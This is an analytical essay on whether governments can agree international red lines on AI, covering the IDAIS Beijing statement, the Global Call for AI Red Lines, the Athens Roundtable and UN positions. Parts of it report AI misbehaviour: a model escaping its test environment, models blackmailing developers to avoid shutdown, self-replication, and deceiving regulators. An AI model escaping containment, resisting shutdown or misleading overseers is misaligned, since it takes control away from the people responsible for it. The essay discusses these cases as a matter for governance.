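# Can governments agree red lines on AI before they have AI diplomats and a shared vocabulary?

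## What a red line on AI is and what diplomacy needs to agree one

A red line on artificial intelligence (AI) is a specific prohibition on a use or behaviour of AI that the parties treat as non-negotiable. Many scientists, officials and political leaders want governments to agree on such prohibitions soon, and the Global Call for AI Red Lines, launched in September 2025, asked for an agreement by the end of 2026. Critics of an early agreement object that governments are not yet equipped to negotiate one. Cold War arms control came to rely on trained negotiators and on terms that both sides understood, and the critics say that states have neither for AI.

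### The claim in *The Age of AI*

The vocabulary part of the objection has a well-known source in *The Age of AI: And Our Human Future* (2021), by the former US secretary of state Henry Kissinger, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the computer scientist Daniel Huttenlocher. They wrote that few eras had faced so complex a challenge with so little consensus about its nature or "even the vocabulary necessary for discussing it" (quoted in Frank Diana's blog post *The Age Of AI*). They advised starting to talk anyway, warning that "if a crisis comes, it will be too late to begin discussing these issues" (quoted in Gardels's review for the magazine Noema, *The Age Of AI Scrambles Strategy*).

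Another review, Gizmodo's *Countries and Companies Have No Idea What Each Other Are Working On*, put this more strongly, concluding that the institutions in charge of the most dangerous AI had "yet to even develop a shared vocabulary to begin a dialogue". That is the reviewer's paraphrase, and it treats a shared vocabulary as a precondition for talks. Schmidt (2022), in *AI, Great Power Competition & National Security*, an essay that draws in part on the book, instead treated it as one product of talks. He argued that the major powers had to discuss AI weapons "if only to develop a common vocabulary of strategic concepts" and to get some sense of each other's red lines.

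The book claims that in 2021 the major powers had no common language for the military dangers of AI. Anyone who wants to postpone red lines until that vocabulary is ready also needs to show that governments cannot agree limits without it, which takes different evidence.

Governments had been discussing autonomous weapons at the United Nations since 2014, so Schmidt somewhat overstated the lack of diplomacy in 2021 when he spoke of the danger that a computer might start a war by mistake and said that there were "no such diplomatic discussions right now". He was speaking at the Council on Foreign Relations' *Malcolm and Carolyn Wiener Annual Lecture on Science and Technology*. At the same event, Marc Rotenberg of the Center for AI and Digital Policy pointed out that the United States had already contributed to AI principles at the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, and to AI guidelines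 at the G20. Governments therefore had some common language, but it was general, and rivals could learn little from it about each other's military plans.

Kissinger also mentioned that warning an adversary about a danger may teach the adversary about something it has not yet developed. Governments would still have this reason to keep quiet even if they shared a vocabulary.

### Prohibitions on people and prohibitions on systems

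Red lines on AI come in two kinds. A use red line limits what people may do with AI. One example is a rule that no government may let an AI system decide on a nuclear launch. A behaviour red line limits what an AI system may do, whatever its user asks. The standard example is a rule that no system may copy itself without authorisation.

Governments would enforce red lines on use differently from red lines on behaviour. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, and eight other members of an expert council explain the difference in the World Economic Forum's *AI red lines*. Under rules on use, as with most rules on human conduct, the authorities punish a violation after it happens. Rules on behaviour, like those for aircraft or nuclear plants, can require the maker to build and test the system so that the violation does not happen. A state that accepts a use red line is mostly promising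 something about its own officials and citizens, but to accept a behaviour red line it must also regulate the companies that build the systems and have some way of knowing whether they have complied.

Russell and the other council members wanted a red line to have three properties: clarity, obvious unacceptability and universality. They admitted that several items on their own list fell short. Advice on weapons of mass destruction is hard to define because what counts as effective help depends on the asker's intent and background knowledge. Defamation and discrimination are difficult for another reason, since the law differs from country to country. Better drafting might solve the problem with weapons advice, but it would help less with discrimination, because countries protect different groups and a clearer text might only make their disagreement more visible.

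### The forms an agreement can take

Governments can adopt a red line with more or less legal force. A norm is a shared expectation among states about proper conduct, whether or not they have written it into law. The abstention from using nuclear weapons since 1945 is often given as an example. A political commitment is a public promise that carries no legal obligation. Schmidt proposed one in 2022, arguing that the United States should publicly affirm that only humans can authorise the use of nuclear weapons, and then seek similar commitments from other states. A legally binding instrument, meaning a treaty or a protocol to one, creates obligations under international law. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, for instance, bound the United States and the Soviet Union to eliminate a whole class of missiles.

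These forms do not all need the same precision. Leaders can promise human control of nuclear weapons in one sentence without defining what "control" requires in practice. A treaty that relies on inspectors to count things must specify what they count. A framework convention falls between the two, with states accepting general duties first and negotiating the details in later protocols. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an OECD guest post that does not represent the organisation's position, names a framework convention as a possible form for an agreement on AI.

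Robin Geiss, director of the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, warned in a lecture at Tsinghua University in Beijing that a major global convention on military AI was unlikely in the short term. He urged governments and industry to pursue pragmatic dialogue, Carol Yang reported in the South China Morning Post. People who say governments are not ready to agree red lines may well be thinking of a treaty, while those who say they are ready may be thinking of a joint statement.

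### Four things that "vocabulary" can mean

The complaint about a missing vocabulary runs together at least four things: names, definitions, thresholds and categories of incident.

The simplest thing two delegations need is a set of names, with words in both languages that refer to roughly the same things. *The Path to AI Arms Control* (2023), by Henry A. Kissinger and the political scientist Graham Allison, describes how nuclear strategists built up a "conceptual arsenal" of such words. They distinguished a first strike from a second strike, and deterrence from extended deterrence, which is a pledge to protect an ally so that it doesn't need to build its own bomb. For AI, *The State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 4)* (2021) calls for a "shared vernacular" and suggests that Americans and Chinese translate and interpret each other's work to avoid misunderstanding.

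People who use the same name for a red line may disagree about what it covers. The OECD post describes autonomous self-replication as an AI system "copying or improving itself without human approval". Russell and the other council members describe it as a system autonomously creating copies of itself. An AI that rewrote its own code without permission, but made no copy, would cross the OECD post's line but not the council's. The descriptions differ even though both texts come from advocates of red lines who write in English and broadly agree with each other.

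The OECD post offers a method for narrowing such gaps. Drafters mark out behaviour that is definitely acceptable and behaviour that is definitely not, then work through cases until little doubt remains about the area between. This is easier for copying, which is an identifiable action, than for "power-seeking", since a system that gathers more computing power may simply be doing what its user asked. The post tries out a wording that would forbid acts that leave the system with a "substantially greater capability to achieve goals in future", but "substantially" still needs a number or a test to define it.

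A threshold is the number or test that determines when a rule or a duty to notify begins to apply. Nuclear negotiators could limit the number of missile launchers. For a red line on help with biological weapons, negotiators would have to decide how much help is too much for a person of a given skill level. Two governments might agree on what kind of help to forbid and still disagree about where to set the limit, perhaps because one of them has a company whose model would slightly exceed it.

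An incident channel is a line through which governments, such as those of the United States and China, can warn each other of serious AI incidents. The people at either end must know which events call for a message, so categories of incident matter. In Schmidt's example, an AI-enabled cyber weapon might adapt after release and spread well beyond its intended targets. The country that suffers the damage needs to know whether it was an attack, an accident or a weapon that escaped its makers' control, because a reply that is sensible in one case could be disastrous in another. Officials can use such categories without a full theory of the technology.

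### Three things that "diplomats" can mean

The complaint about missing diplomats can refer to officials, to technical advisers or to the channels between governments.

The officials need to be responsible for AI, have enough authority to speak for their government, and have a government position to represent. Even a well-trained negotiator cannot promise much if their defence and trade ministries disagree about AI. Kissinger and Allison thought the work had to begin at home, with a national commission, but saw no reason for talks between Washington and Beijing to wait until it had finished.

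Technical advisers tell the officials what a proposed rule would mean in practice and whether anyone could check it. At the 2021 lecture Kissinger recalled seminars at Harvard, MIT and Caltech whose concepts were later used in arms control, and complained that the United States had nothing like them for AI. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) makes a similar case from the researchers' side. It offers the Pugwash Conferences, the meetings of scientists that shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995, as a model, and advises AI experts to learn how arms control specialists think about deterrence and verification. Each group lacks knowledge that the other has, and few people know both subjects well.

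A standing channel is an arrangement for the same people, or their successors, to keep meeting. Gardels attributes part of the later Cold War's stability to constant, direct contact at the highest levels. A government can have good officials and advisers but no regular way for them to reach their counterparts, especially after one side has canceled the meetings over an unrelated dispute.

### Official talks, unofficial talks and the single veto

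Diplomats call official talks between governments Track I. Track II means unofficial talks between experts who may advise their governments but cannot commit them. Kissinger and Allison proposed a Track II group of American and Chinese AI scientists, chosen for their judgment and fairness and without formal endorsement from either state. In Track 1.5 talks, officials join the experts, usually in a private capacity. *The State of AI Ethics Report* recommends Track 1.5 and Track II because other disputes can stall official talks. However, experts can spend several years agreeing on a definition that neither government then adopts.

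Many international bodies decide by consensus, so any single state can block a decision. This protects states from commitments they never accepted, but it also means that a failed negotiation is weak evidence of what most governments wanted. A majority vote avoids the veto, but the countries with the most advanced AI may ignore the resulting text.

### Checking that the other side complies

Verification is checking that another party is keeping an agreement. Nuclear weapons were physical objects that were hard to make and could be counted, and Kissinger and Allison observe that constraints emerged where each side could see what the other was doing. Schmidt doubted that AI would allow this. A trained system is easy to copy and can run on fairly small machines, and in 2022 he judged that detecting one or proving its absence was "difficult or impossible with present technology".

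Behaviour red lines need a different kind of check. The developer would have to present a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given purpose in a given setting. According to the OECD post, developers probably cannot do this for many current systems built on large language models, because nobody can yet trace well enough why such a model produces what it does. Verification depends on definitions, since an inspector has to know what to look for. But a government could accept a definition in full and still refuse to sign because it had no way to detect violations.

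### What the evidence can show

Five kinds of evidence bear on whether a lack of shared vocabulary, a lack of AI diplomats or opposed interests has held governments back. We can use reasoned argument to test whether governments need settled terms to reach agreement, by looking for a workable way to agree without them. Argument can't show how often governments would agree that way, but past agreements can. A single treaty that left a central term undefined would disprove the claim that settled terms must always come first, although treaties on missiles or biological weapons are an imperfect guide to agreements on software.

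Side-by-side definitions show where American and Chinese experts mean different things by the same word. But governments may not use the words as their experts do, and a difference on paper may never have delayed a negotiation. Counts of officials and delegations can show which governments could staff a serious negotiation, but a country with a small foreign ministry may still take part by borrowing advisers from a university or joining an agreement that others have drafted.

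The record of talks and declarations comes closest to showing what prevents agreement. If the obstacle is vocabulary, drafts should stall over definitions and progress once delegates settle them. If it is a shortage of people, seats should be empty and some governments should send no comments because nobody at home can write them. If it is opposed interests, a government should refuse even when it has capable staff in the room and accepts the definition. None of these signs is foolproof, because a delegation that dislikes a prohibition can always ask for more work on the definitions, which sounds better than refusing. Its actions after it gets the definition it asked for are better evidence than the reason it gave.

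## The proposals that governments set limits now

### The Beijing statement of 2024

In March 2024 senior AI scientists from China, the United States and other countries agreed on a short list of things that no AI system should do. They met in Beijing under the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of unofficial meetings. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) contains five red lines:

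- Replication and improvement: a system must not be able to copy or improve itself unless humans explicitly approve and assist. Building a new system of similar or greater ability counts too.
- Power seeking: a system must not act to increase its own power and influence "unduly".
- Help with weapons: a system must not substantially improve anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the conventions on biological and chemical weapons.
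- Cyberattacks: a system must not be able to carry out attacks on its own that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm.
- Deception: a system must not be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could or would cross the other four lines.

All five are behaviour red lines. A general who let an AI system decide whether to launch nuclear weapons would break none of them, provided the system followed its instructions. The line on deception protects the other four, because a test for dangerous abilities is useless if the system can hide them from the tester.

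The scientists set no thresholds for "unduly", "substantially", "serious" or "consistently". They asked instead for work on measurement to be finished before systems came close to crossing the lines. They put the burden of proof on developers, who would have to offer rigorous experiments, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs. Governments would register models and training runs above certain thresholds of computing power or capability, which the scientists also did not specify. A country whose rules failed an international audit would lose access to global markets.

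The statement is good evidence that Chinese and American scientists can agree on a page of wording. They managed this partly by leaving the difficult terms undefined, and their agreement did not bind any government.

### The Global Call for AI Red Lines

The most prominent appeal to governments came eighteen months later, on 22 September 2025, as leaders gathered for the UN General Assembly. Two non-profit groups, the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA) and The Future Society, launched the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, working with Mark Nitzberg of the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley. They demanded that governments reach an international agreement on red lines by the end of 2026, with the lines already operational and robust means of enforcing them in place.

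Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for 'red lines' on AI* counted more than 200 signatories at the call's launch, including ten Nobel laureates. By mid-2026 the organisers listed over 300 people and 90 organisations. The former presidents Mary Robinson of Ireland and Juan Manuel Santos of Colombia signed, as did Ahmet Üzümcü, who used to run the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. The computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio also signed. The Chinese signatories include Andrew Yao and Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance and the AI developer Z.ai. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed as an individual.

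This is unusually broad support for a text on AI policy, and the Chinese signatories make it hard to dismiss as a Western project. But the organisers invited people and organisations to sign, not states. Most of the politicians who signed have left high office, so they can lend the proposal prestige without having to win a defence ministry's approval. The signatories also endorsed red lines in general, which is easier than endorsing a particular one.

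The organisers offered ten examples. Six concern uses:

- giving AI systems authority over nuclear launches or other critical nuclear command decisions
- killing people with autonomous weapons that lack meaningful human control
- social scoring and mass surveillance
- AI that passes as human without disclosing what it is
- sexual abuse images of children, and hidden or manipulative interactions with minors
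- manipulating large populations with systems more persuasive than human experts

The organisers classed the other four as behaviours. These cover the uncontrolled release of AI agents that can disrupt critical infrastructure, AI help with weapons of mass destruction, unauthorised self-replication, and systems that people cannot shut down immediately after losing control of them. The classification is loose, because a person has to release a cyberattack agent, and a rule against releasing one binds that person at least as much as the agent.

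The organisers outlined an enforcement system in which a treaty would harmonise the rules, national regulators would license advanced systems and punish violations, and an international body would check compliance. That body would be modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities. They thought the existing network of government AI safety institutes could play a part.

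The Call asks for a negotiated agreement, but their timetable would only have started negotiations by the end of 2026. They hoped that governments would endorse some initial red lines at the AI summit in India in February, and that a UN meeting in Geneva in July would produce a document defining a set of them. By the end of the year, they hoped that either the General Assembly would pass a resolution welcoming the red lines and inviting negotiations, or a group of willing ministers would announce talks on a treaty.

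### The complaint that the Call names no lines

The organisers did not ask anyone to endorse the ten examples. CIVICUS Lens' *Setting clear red lines for AI is not about stifling innovation*, an interview about the campaign, explains that the campaign prescribes no definitive list and leaves the lines to be decided through international scientific and diplomatic dialogue. Gizmodo's *AI Experts Urgently Call on Governments to Think About Maybe Doing Something* mocked the lack of specific policy prescriptions.

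A red line implies a point that observers can see somebody cross, but several of the examples have no such point, which is a more serious problem than vagueness. The organisers cite companies' own assessments from 2025, in which Anthropic rated the risk of people misusing its newest models for biological weapons as medium and OpenAI rated it as high. The Call's example on weapons sets no threshold for "facilitate", so if governments signed it as it stands, each could decide that no company on its territory had broken it.

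Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who directs CeSIA, largely accepted the point in an online reply to critics. Segerie agreed that the next step was to push for concrete red lines, mentioned having run a workshop that day to prioritise them, and asked for better proposals. The organisers also wanted specialists to draft the lines in their own fields. They pointed to a March 2026 report in which the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons began listing ways people might misuse AI to make chemical weapons.

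This is a reasonable way to run a campaign. A fixed list would probably have attracted fewer signatures, since a person who wants to keep AI away from nuclear launches may not object to self-improving software. But we cannot tell from the signatures which prohibitions even the signatories would accept. Segerie's claim that almost all members of the UN Security Council favour "AI regulation or setting red lines" has a similar weakness, because a government can support regulation and still reject every prohibition on the list.

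### The Athens Roundtable

The Future Society tried to get further on 4 December 2025, when it held a closed session on red lines with 76 experts from 16 countries. The session was part of the Athens Roundtable, an annual conference on AI and law that met that year in London. The experts came from governments, AI companies, universities and campaign groups, and included people from the OECD, UNESCO and national AI safety institutes. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* gives the results and warns that its red lines had notable support but not full consensus.

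Participants discussed seven areas: manipulation and children's safety; loss of control; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; cyberattacks; control of critical infrastructure; autonomous weapons and military escalation; and human rights and justice. Some of the red lines they considered go well beyond the Call's examples. One would deny advanced models access to large financial and cloud computing services so that they couldn't acquire resources. Another would stop any AI system from deciding a criminal sentence.

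On manipulation and self-improvement, they had trouble defining the limits. They could not settle what counts as "material" manipulation or how to prove that an AI system had caused psychological harm. They expected any limit on self-improvement to look arbitrary, because companies were already using AI to build better AI and the process has no natural stopping point. On weapons of mass destruction, the main obstacle they named was rivalry between the United States and China. Existing treaties already supply much of the language, and several participants preferred to have courts apply those treaties to AI rather than negotiate a new one that might be weaker. Even so, they wanted weapons experts to turn their knowledge into vocabulary that AI developers could use in safety filters.

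In the organisers' own workshop, the lack of agreed terms was a real difficulty for some red lines and a minor one for others. The participants did not list too few trained negotiators as an obstacle, but they were experts speaking off the record and may not have thought much about how foreign ministries are staffed.

They broadly agreed not to wait for an ambitious treaty, and preferred to write red lines into government purchasing rules, sector regulations and model laws that countries could adapt. These measures are more modest than the binding global agreement that the same organisation had helped to demand ten weeks earlier.

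### Three candidate lines compared

Nuclear launch, AI passing as human and self-replication are among the simplest candidates. Even so, the proposals differ on what each would forbid.

The Global Call's example of a red line on nuclear launch would forbid governments to delegate the decision to an AI system. The line discussed at the Athens Roundtable would prohibit any AI system with the *capability* to trigger a launch autonomously, so a state that built such a system but kept it switched off would violate the Athens line while complying with the Global Call's. Neither rule needs much technical vocabulary, but compliance is harder to check because nuclear powers are unlikely to let inspectors into their command systems. The Athens participants added that an outsider could not easily tell whether a human had made the decision or just rubber-stamped the machine's recommendation.

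Neither the Beijing statement nor the Athens list includes a ban on AI passing as human. The Call's example would ban systems that lead users to believe they are dealing with a human, unless the system discloses that it is an AI. The OECD guest post by supporters of red lines is broader, treating impersonation as a forbidden use when someone directs an AI to mimic a person and as a forbidden behaviour when the AI itself claims to be human. A video that copied a politician's voice but was labelled as AI-generated would satisfy the Call's wording and might still break the OECD post's rule on use. A ban on passing as human is probably the easiest of the three lines to check, at least for public chatbots, because a regulator can pose as a customer and ask the chatbot whether it is human.

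In Beijing, the IDAIS scientists required both human approval and human assistance for self-replication. The Call's organisers cite a consensus of Chinese and American scientists for their version, but it requires only authorisation, and it covers self-improvement only where it is "significant". A system that could copy itself with permission but without help would therefore violate the Beijing wording but not the Call's. The Athens participants counted self-replication among the unacceptable risks, but the ban they discussed was on systems that update their own weights (the numbers that determine a model's behaviour) in real time.

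| Red line | Proposal | Definition | Threshold | Verification | Responsible body |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear launch | Global Call | No delegation of launch or "critical" command decisions | None for "critical" | Audits in general, nothing specific to nuclear command | A new IAEA-style body, with national regulators |
| Nuclear launch | The Future Society (Athens) | No system able to trigger a launch by itself | Any such capability | None | Existing UN talks on autonomous weapons |
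| Passing as human | Global Call | No posing as human without disclosure | Disclosure, in no particular form | Audits in general | As for nuclear launch |
| Self-replication | IDAIS | No copying or improving without human approval and help | Any copy; for new systems, "similar or greater abilities" | Evidence from the developer, international audit of national rules | National regulators and unnamed international institutions |
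| Self-replication | Global Call | No copying or "significant" improvement without authorisation | None for "significant" | Audits in general | As for nuclear launch |
| Self-replication | The Future Society (Athens) | No real-time updating of a system's own weights; no separate rule on copying | Any autonomous update | Logs from computing providers, monitoring of models' reasoning | AI safety institutes, to set thresholds |

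Each proposal includes some kind of definition, but none has a verification method that inspectors could use now. A competent drafting committee could probably settle the differences in wording in a few meetings. That would still leave open how to inspect a nuclear command system or prove that a model cannot copy itself.

### What UN officials have asked for

Senior UN officials took up the phrase "red lines" in 2026, with meanings that differ from the Call's and from each other's.

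The Secretary-General, António Guterres, made red lines the second of four priorities in July at the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva (*Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights*). The Call's organisers had wanted that meeting to produce an agreed set of red lines. Guterres's red lines included the principles that AI must never strip away dignity or entrench discrimination, and that humans must make the high-stakes decisions in justice, healthcare and policing. He separately made two demands that look much more like red lines in the Call's sense: an international ban on "killer robots", and a pledge by companies never to let their AI generate sexual images of children. Guterres had already asked for a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons by the following year when he spoke at the Security Council in September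 2025, as Segerie recorded.

Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, made the more direct appeal. In *HRC63* (2026), his opening statement to the Human Rights Council on 7 September, he asked the countries that host AI, and those in its supply chains, to "come together around agreed red lines", with independent verification. These are the few governments whose consent matters most. He also offered something close to a threshold, calling an AI "too powerful" if it escapes its testing environment or blackmails its developers to avoid being turned off.

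Stanciuc (2026), in *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*, pointed out that both examples had precedents. In July OpenAI had confirmed that one of its models broke out of an isolated test environment and reached Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and more than one lab had published tests in which models behaved in ways resembling blackmail. An advantage of Türk's test is that people can observe the event. But by the time a model has escaped, the harm may already be under way, and the Call's organisers wanted limits that prevent this. A government would also need to know whether blackmail in a staged test counts, or only blackmail of a real employee.

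### Surveys of experts and the public

Polls provide little evidence of which prohibitions people would support. According to the OECD post, thousands of citizens and experts gave priority to "clear and enforceable red lines for advanced AI" in a consultation for the 2025 AI Action Summit in Paris and a separate civil society poll. That phrase is hard to oppose, and respondents who agree with it may have different things in mind, such as deepfakes, autonomous weapons or runaway software.

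Most of the 350 experts surveyed by the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) about the future of AI thought that governance was failing, but people who share that view may want quite different remedies. The *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025), from the University of Oxford, combined an expert survey with a public consultation. It was more useful on this question because it discussed red lines separately from thresholds for training compute and for capabilities. To learn which red lines have support, a pollster would have to ask people about specific wordings and mention the drawbacks of each, such as a delay in releasing a useful model.

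### The Call's demand weeks before its deadline

By early December 2026 governments had not reached the agreement that the Call demanded. Within six months of the launch, its organisers had run six workshops in five countries and dealt with diplomats from more than twenty. They reported that the same six areas of risk came up "independently" at every workshop. The organisers convened the workshops themselves, which weakens this as evidence of agreement, and agreeing that cyberattacks are a concern is still far from agreeing on a rule about them.

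The official meetings produced less than the timetable required. The Geneva dialogue in July was not meant to produce a treaty, the Miami Herald reported, and a second meeting was to follow in New York in 2027. In September, 22 leaders signed a Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). They did not specify the capability thresholds at which governments should act.

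On 9 November France hosted the launch of the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Six countries and ten AI companies signed it, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*). The companies promised shutdown mechanisms and outside testing. The text sets no shared limits on risk, and CeSIA complained that it lacked effective enforcement. Two weeks later President Emmanuel Macron proposed making market access conditional on accepting the Call's principles, which resembles the penalty the Beijing scientists had suggested in 2024.

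Macron was speaking by video to a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown, Barbados. Guterres, who leaves office at the end of December, asked states there to "begin discussions" on a framework for managing AI risks, as dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework* reported. Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026) gave the new target date, almost a year after the Call's. WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026) reported that Guterres also wanted countries to develop comparable assessments and common terminology. He thus regarded the vocabulary as unfinished and asked governments to work on it during those discussions.

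On the Athens participants' list of opportunities, the last meeting before the deadline is the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December. The United States, which is hosting the summit, was not an original signatory of either the leaders' call or the Paris Call.

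## Arguments for agreeing first and for preparing first

Guterres asked governments to begin talks and develop common terminology at the same time. Others think one of these has to come first. Hardly anyone in the debate opposes talking, so the dispute is mostly about whether governments should commit themselves now, with the terms they have, or later, with better definitions, tests and expertise.

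### Acting before the harm is clear

People who want governments to agree first usually argue that AI could do serious harm within a few years, that governments need longer than that to build institutions, and that a government that waits for the institutions will therefore face the harm without any rules. The former US national security adviser Jake Sullivan (2026), in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, gives some support for the second claim. Washington and Beijing needed more than a year to negotiate one simple statement on keeping humans in control of nuclear weapons. Sullivan concludes that engagement cannot wait. A sceptic might instead conclude that governments could not agree ten harder prohibitions in time.

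Governments sometimes act quickly. In IPS Journal's *Everyone involved, no one in charge*, a former OECD official recalls that they quickly set up the International Energy Agency after the oil shocks of the 1970s, without waiting for a perfect institutional fit. But they acted after the shock, which may be too late if an AI system has already copied itself across the internet.

The British scholar David Collingridge described the general problem in 1980. Early in a technology's life, people can still control it but know too little about its harms to justify doing so. Yet "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow", as Genus and Stirling quote him in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*. *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains that this knowledge comes late because a young technology is still changing, and its effects become visible only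 once people have deployed it widely and built it into the economy.

Supporters of early red lines rely on the second half of the dilemma, and control of AI is already expensive. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the London think tank Chatham House, notes that Britain promised its AI Safety Institute £100 million over two years, less than major AI companies spend in a week.

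The first half of the dilemma supports preparing first, because governments that know little about a harm may prohibit the wrong thing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written with guidance from more than 100 independent experts, calls the modern version the "evidence dilemma". Acting too early can entrench measures that don't work, while waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed.

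Collingridge favoured decisions that are easy to correct and keeping several technical options open, not simply early control. Genus and Stirling complain that people cite his dilemma far more often than they engage with the rest of his work. On his view, the case for an early red line depends on the harm. Governments can lift a ban on self-replication that turns out to be unnecessary, but they may be unable to recall a system that has escaped. The case is weaker for AI that passes as human, because governments can watch that harm build up and legislate once they understand it better.

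A ban is easy to correct only if the agreement provides a way to relax it or withdraw. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Lennart Finke, 2026) surveys earlier weapons and environmental treaties and finds none that specified when its purpose would be achieved and the whole treaty would end. Finke recommends that a cap on the computing power used to train AI start with a fixed period in which a new organisation works out the conditions for relaxing the cap. A state could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, which is roughly how long the fastest construction of a frontier data centre has taken.

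These provisions are a reasonable answer to the fear of setting the wrong line, but they have drawbacks. AI developers who expect the cap to expire could spend the waiting period preparing for a race. A condition for relaxing the cap also has to track the real danger and be easy to verify. Finke thinks these aims generally conflict, because it is harder to measure progress in safety research than to check that a date has passed.

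### Agreeing on a rule but not on the reasons

Some critics doubt that rivals with very different values and theories of AI risk can agree on prohibitions. In *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement*, the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein (1994) explains that people with such differences manage to agree in law by settling a matter without settling the theory behind it. Sunstein calls this an incompletely theorised agreement.

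Such agreements take several forms. People may accept a general principle but disagree about what it requires, such as whether racial equality requires affirmative action. They may accept a mid-level principle, such as a rule against racial discrimination by governments, but disagree about both the philosophy behind it and the cases it covers. Sunstein is most interested in agreements on a particular result and a narrow rule that explains it. For example, people can accept a speed limit of 60 miles per hour, and agree that a particular driver broke it, without sharing a theory of criminal punishment.

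Sunstein gives the example of a seven-member commission that had to write sentencing guidelines for American federal courts. Its members could not agree on how to rank crimes by the punishment they deserved, and they had no evidence linking small changes in sentences to the amount of crime. They based the guidelines mainly on the average sentences that judges had given. This produced a usable rule, although any prejudice in the old sentences could have passed into the new ones.

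Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, applied the idea to AI policy. They proposed that researchers who worry about present harms and those who worry about more distant ones cooperate on selected policies while keeping their different outlooks. Governments seem able to do something like this. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, a Brookings Institution commentary, describe the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons in much this way. They say each government thought human control was a good idea for its own, perhaps similar, reasons.

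Sunstein's argument works well against the view that Washington and Beijing must first share a philosophy, but much less well against the view that they must first share definitions. The speed limit works because every driver knows what 60 miles per hour means, whereas "self-replication" covers different acts in different proposals. Sunstein also warns that a rule can be bad even when people agree on what it means. For example, a ban on work by anyone under twenty would be clear but neither just nor efficient.

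Governments' reasons for accepting a red line may matter again after they sign. Suppose one government accepts a cap on AI training because it fears losing control of the systems, and another because it fears unemployment. They can sign the same text, but, as Finke points out, they will have trouble deciding when the danger has passed.

### Leaving a term open on purpose

Negotiators who cannot agree on a definition sometimes choose wording that each side can read in its own way, which diplomats call constructive ambiguity. It lets governments sign now and postpone the argument. Sunstein describes something similar in American law, where legislators could often create large regulatory agencies only by agreeing that the rules should be "feasible" or "reasonable" and leaving others to work out what that meant.

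In domestic law, an agency or a court eventually decides what a disputed term means, and the losing side normally has to accept the decision. Often no such body has authority over states, so each government interprets its own promise.

*Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026), a paper on how language models handle unclear words, distinguishes two ways a term can be open, ambiguity and vagueness. An ambiguous word has several distinct meanings. "Harmful", for example, may refer to physical, emotional or reputational harm. A vague word, such as "tall", has one meaning with no sharp boundary. "Self-replication" is ambiguous if one government thinks it includes self-improvement and the other does not, while "substantial" is vague.

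Vagueness is probably a smaller problem for a red line than ambiguity. Two governments can disagree about borderline cases and still recognise a flagrant violation, such as a system that copies itself onto thousands of stolen servers. With an ambiguous term, they may believe they have agreed when they haven't, and find out only when one does something the other thought was forbidden.

People who want to prepare first expect red lines agreed without shared terms to lead to accusations of cheating. In cyber conflict, for example, experts already dispute what counts as an "effect" of an operation, and *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) describes how both sides exploit this. Attackers can operate while denying that they caused any effects, and victims can more easily call an attack illegitimate. AI might help by translating one side's terms into the other's, but the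 imprecision may persist because both sides benefit from it. If governments keep terms vague for that reason, more work on vocabulary will achieve little, because the same interest also keeps them from reaching an agreement.

### How much misreading an agreement can survive

An invented example shows how loose wording can ruin an agreement between governments that both want it. Governments A and B have each promised not to cross a red line. The numbers are made up and stand for how much a government values each outcome:

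- If both comply, each gets 4.
- A government that complies while the other crosses the line gets 0.
- A government that crosses the line gets 3, whatever the other does.

In *The Stag Hunt*, the philosopher Brian Skyrms (2001) illustrates the same payoffs with a story from Rousseau. Hunters can catch a deer only if they all stay at their posts, but each can catch a hare alone. A share of the deer is better than a hare, but a hunter who waits for the deer while the others chase hares gets nothing.

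Suppose A thinks B will comply with probability *p*. Complying is then worth 4*p* to A on average, and crossing is worth 3. A does better by complying only if 4*p* is greater than 3, which means *p* must be above 75%. If A has no idea what B will do and puts the chance at 50%, it will cross the line, even though it would prefer that both complied.

Now suppose A is 90% sure that B is acting in good faith, and assumes that B will certainly cross the line if it isn't. Even in good faith, there is a chance *m* that B reads the line differently and does something A counts as crossing it. A then puts the chance that B complies at 0.9 × (1 − *m*), which exceeds 0.75 only if *m* is less than one in six. If *m* is higher than that, A does better to cross the line itself.

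The limit changes a good deal with the other numbers. The table gives the chance of misreading below which A should still comply.

| A's confidence in B's good faith | Crossing pays 2 | Crossing pays 3 | Crossing pays 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50% | 25% | 12.5% |
| 90% | 44% | 17% | 3% |
| 80% | 37.5% | 6% | No chance low enough |
| 70% | 29% | No chance low enough | No chance low enough |

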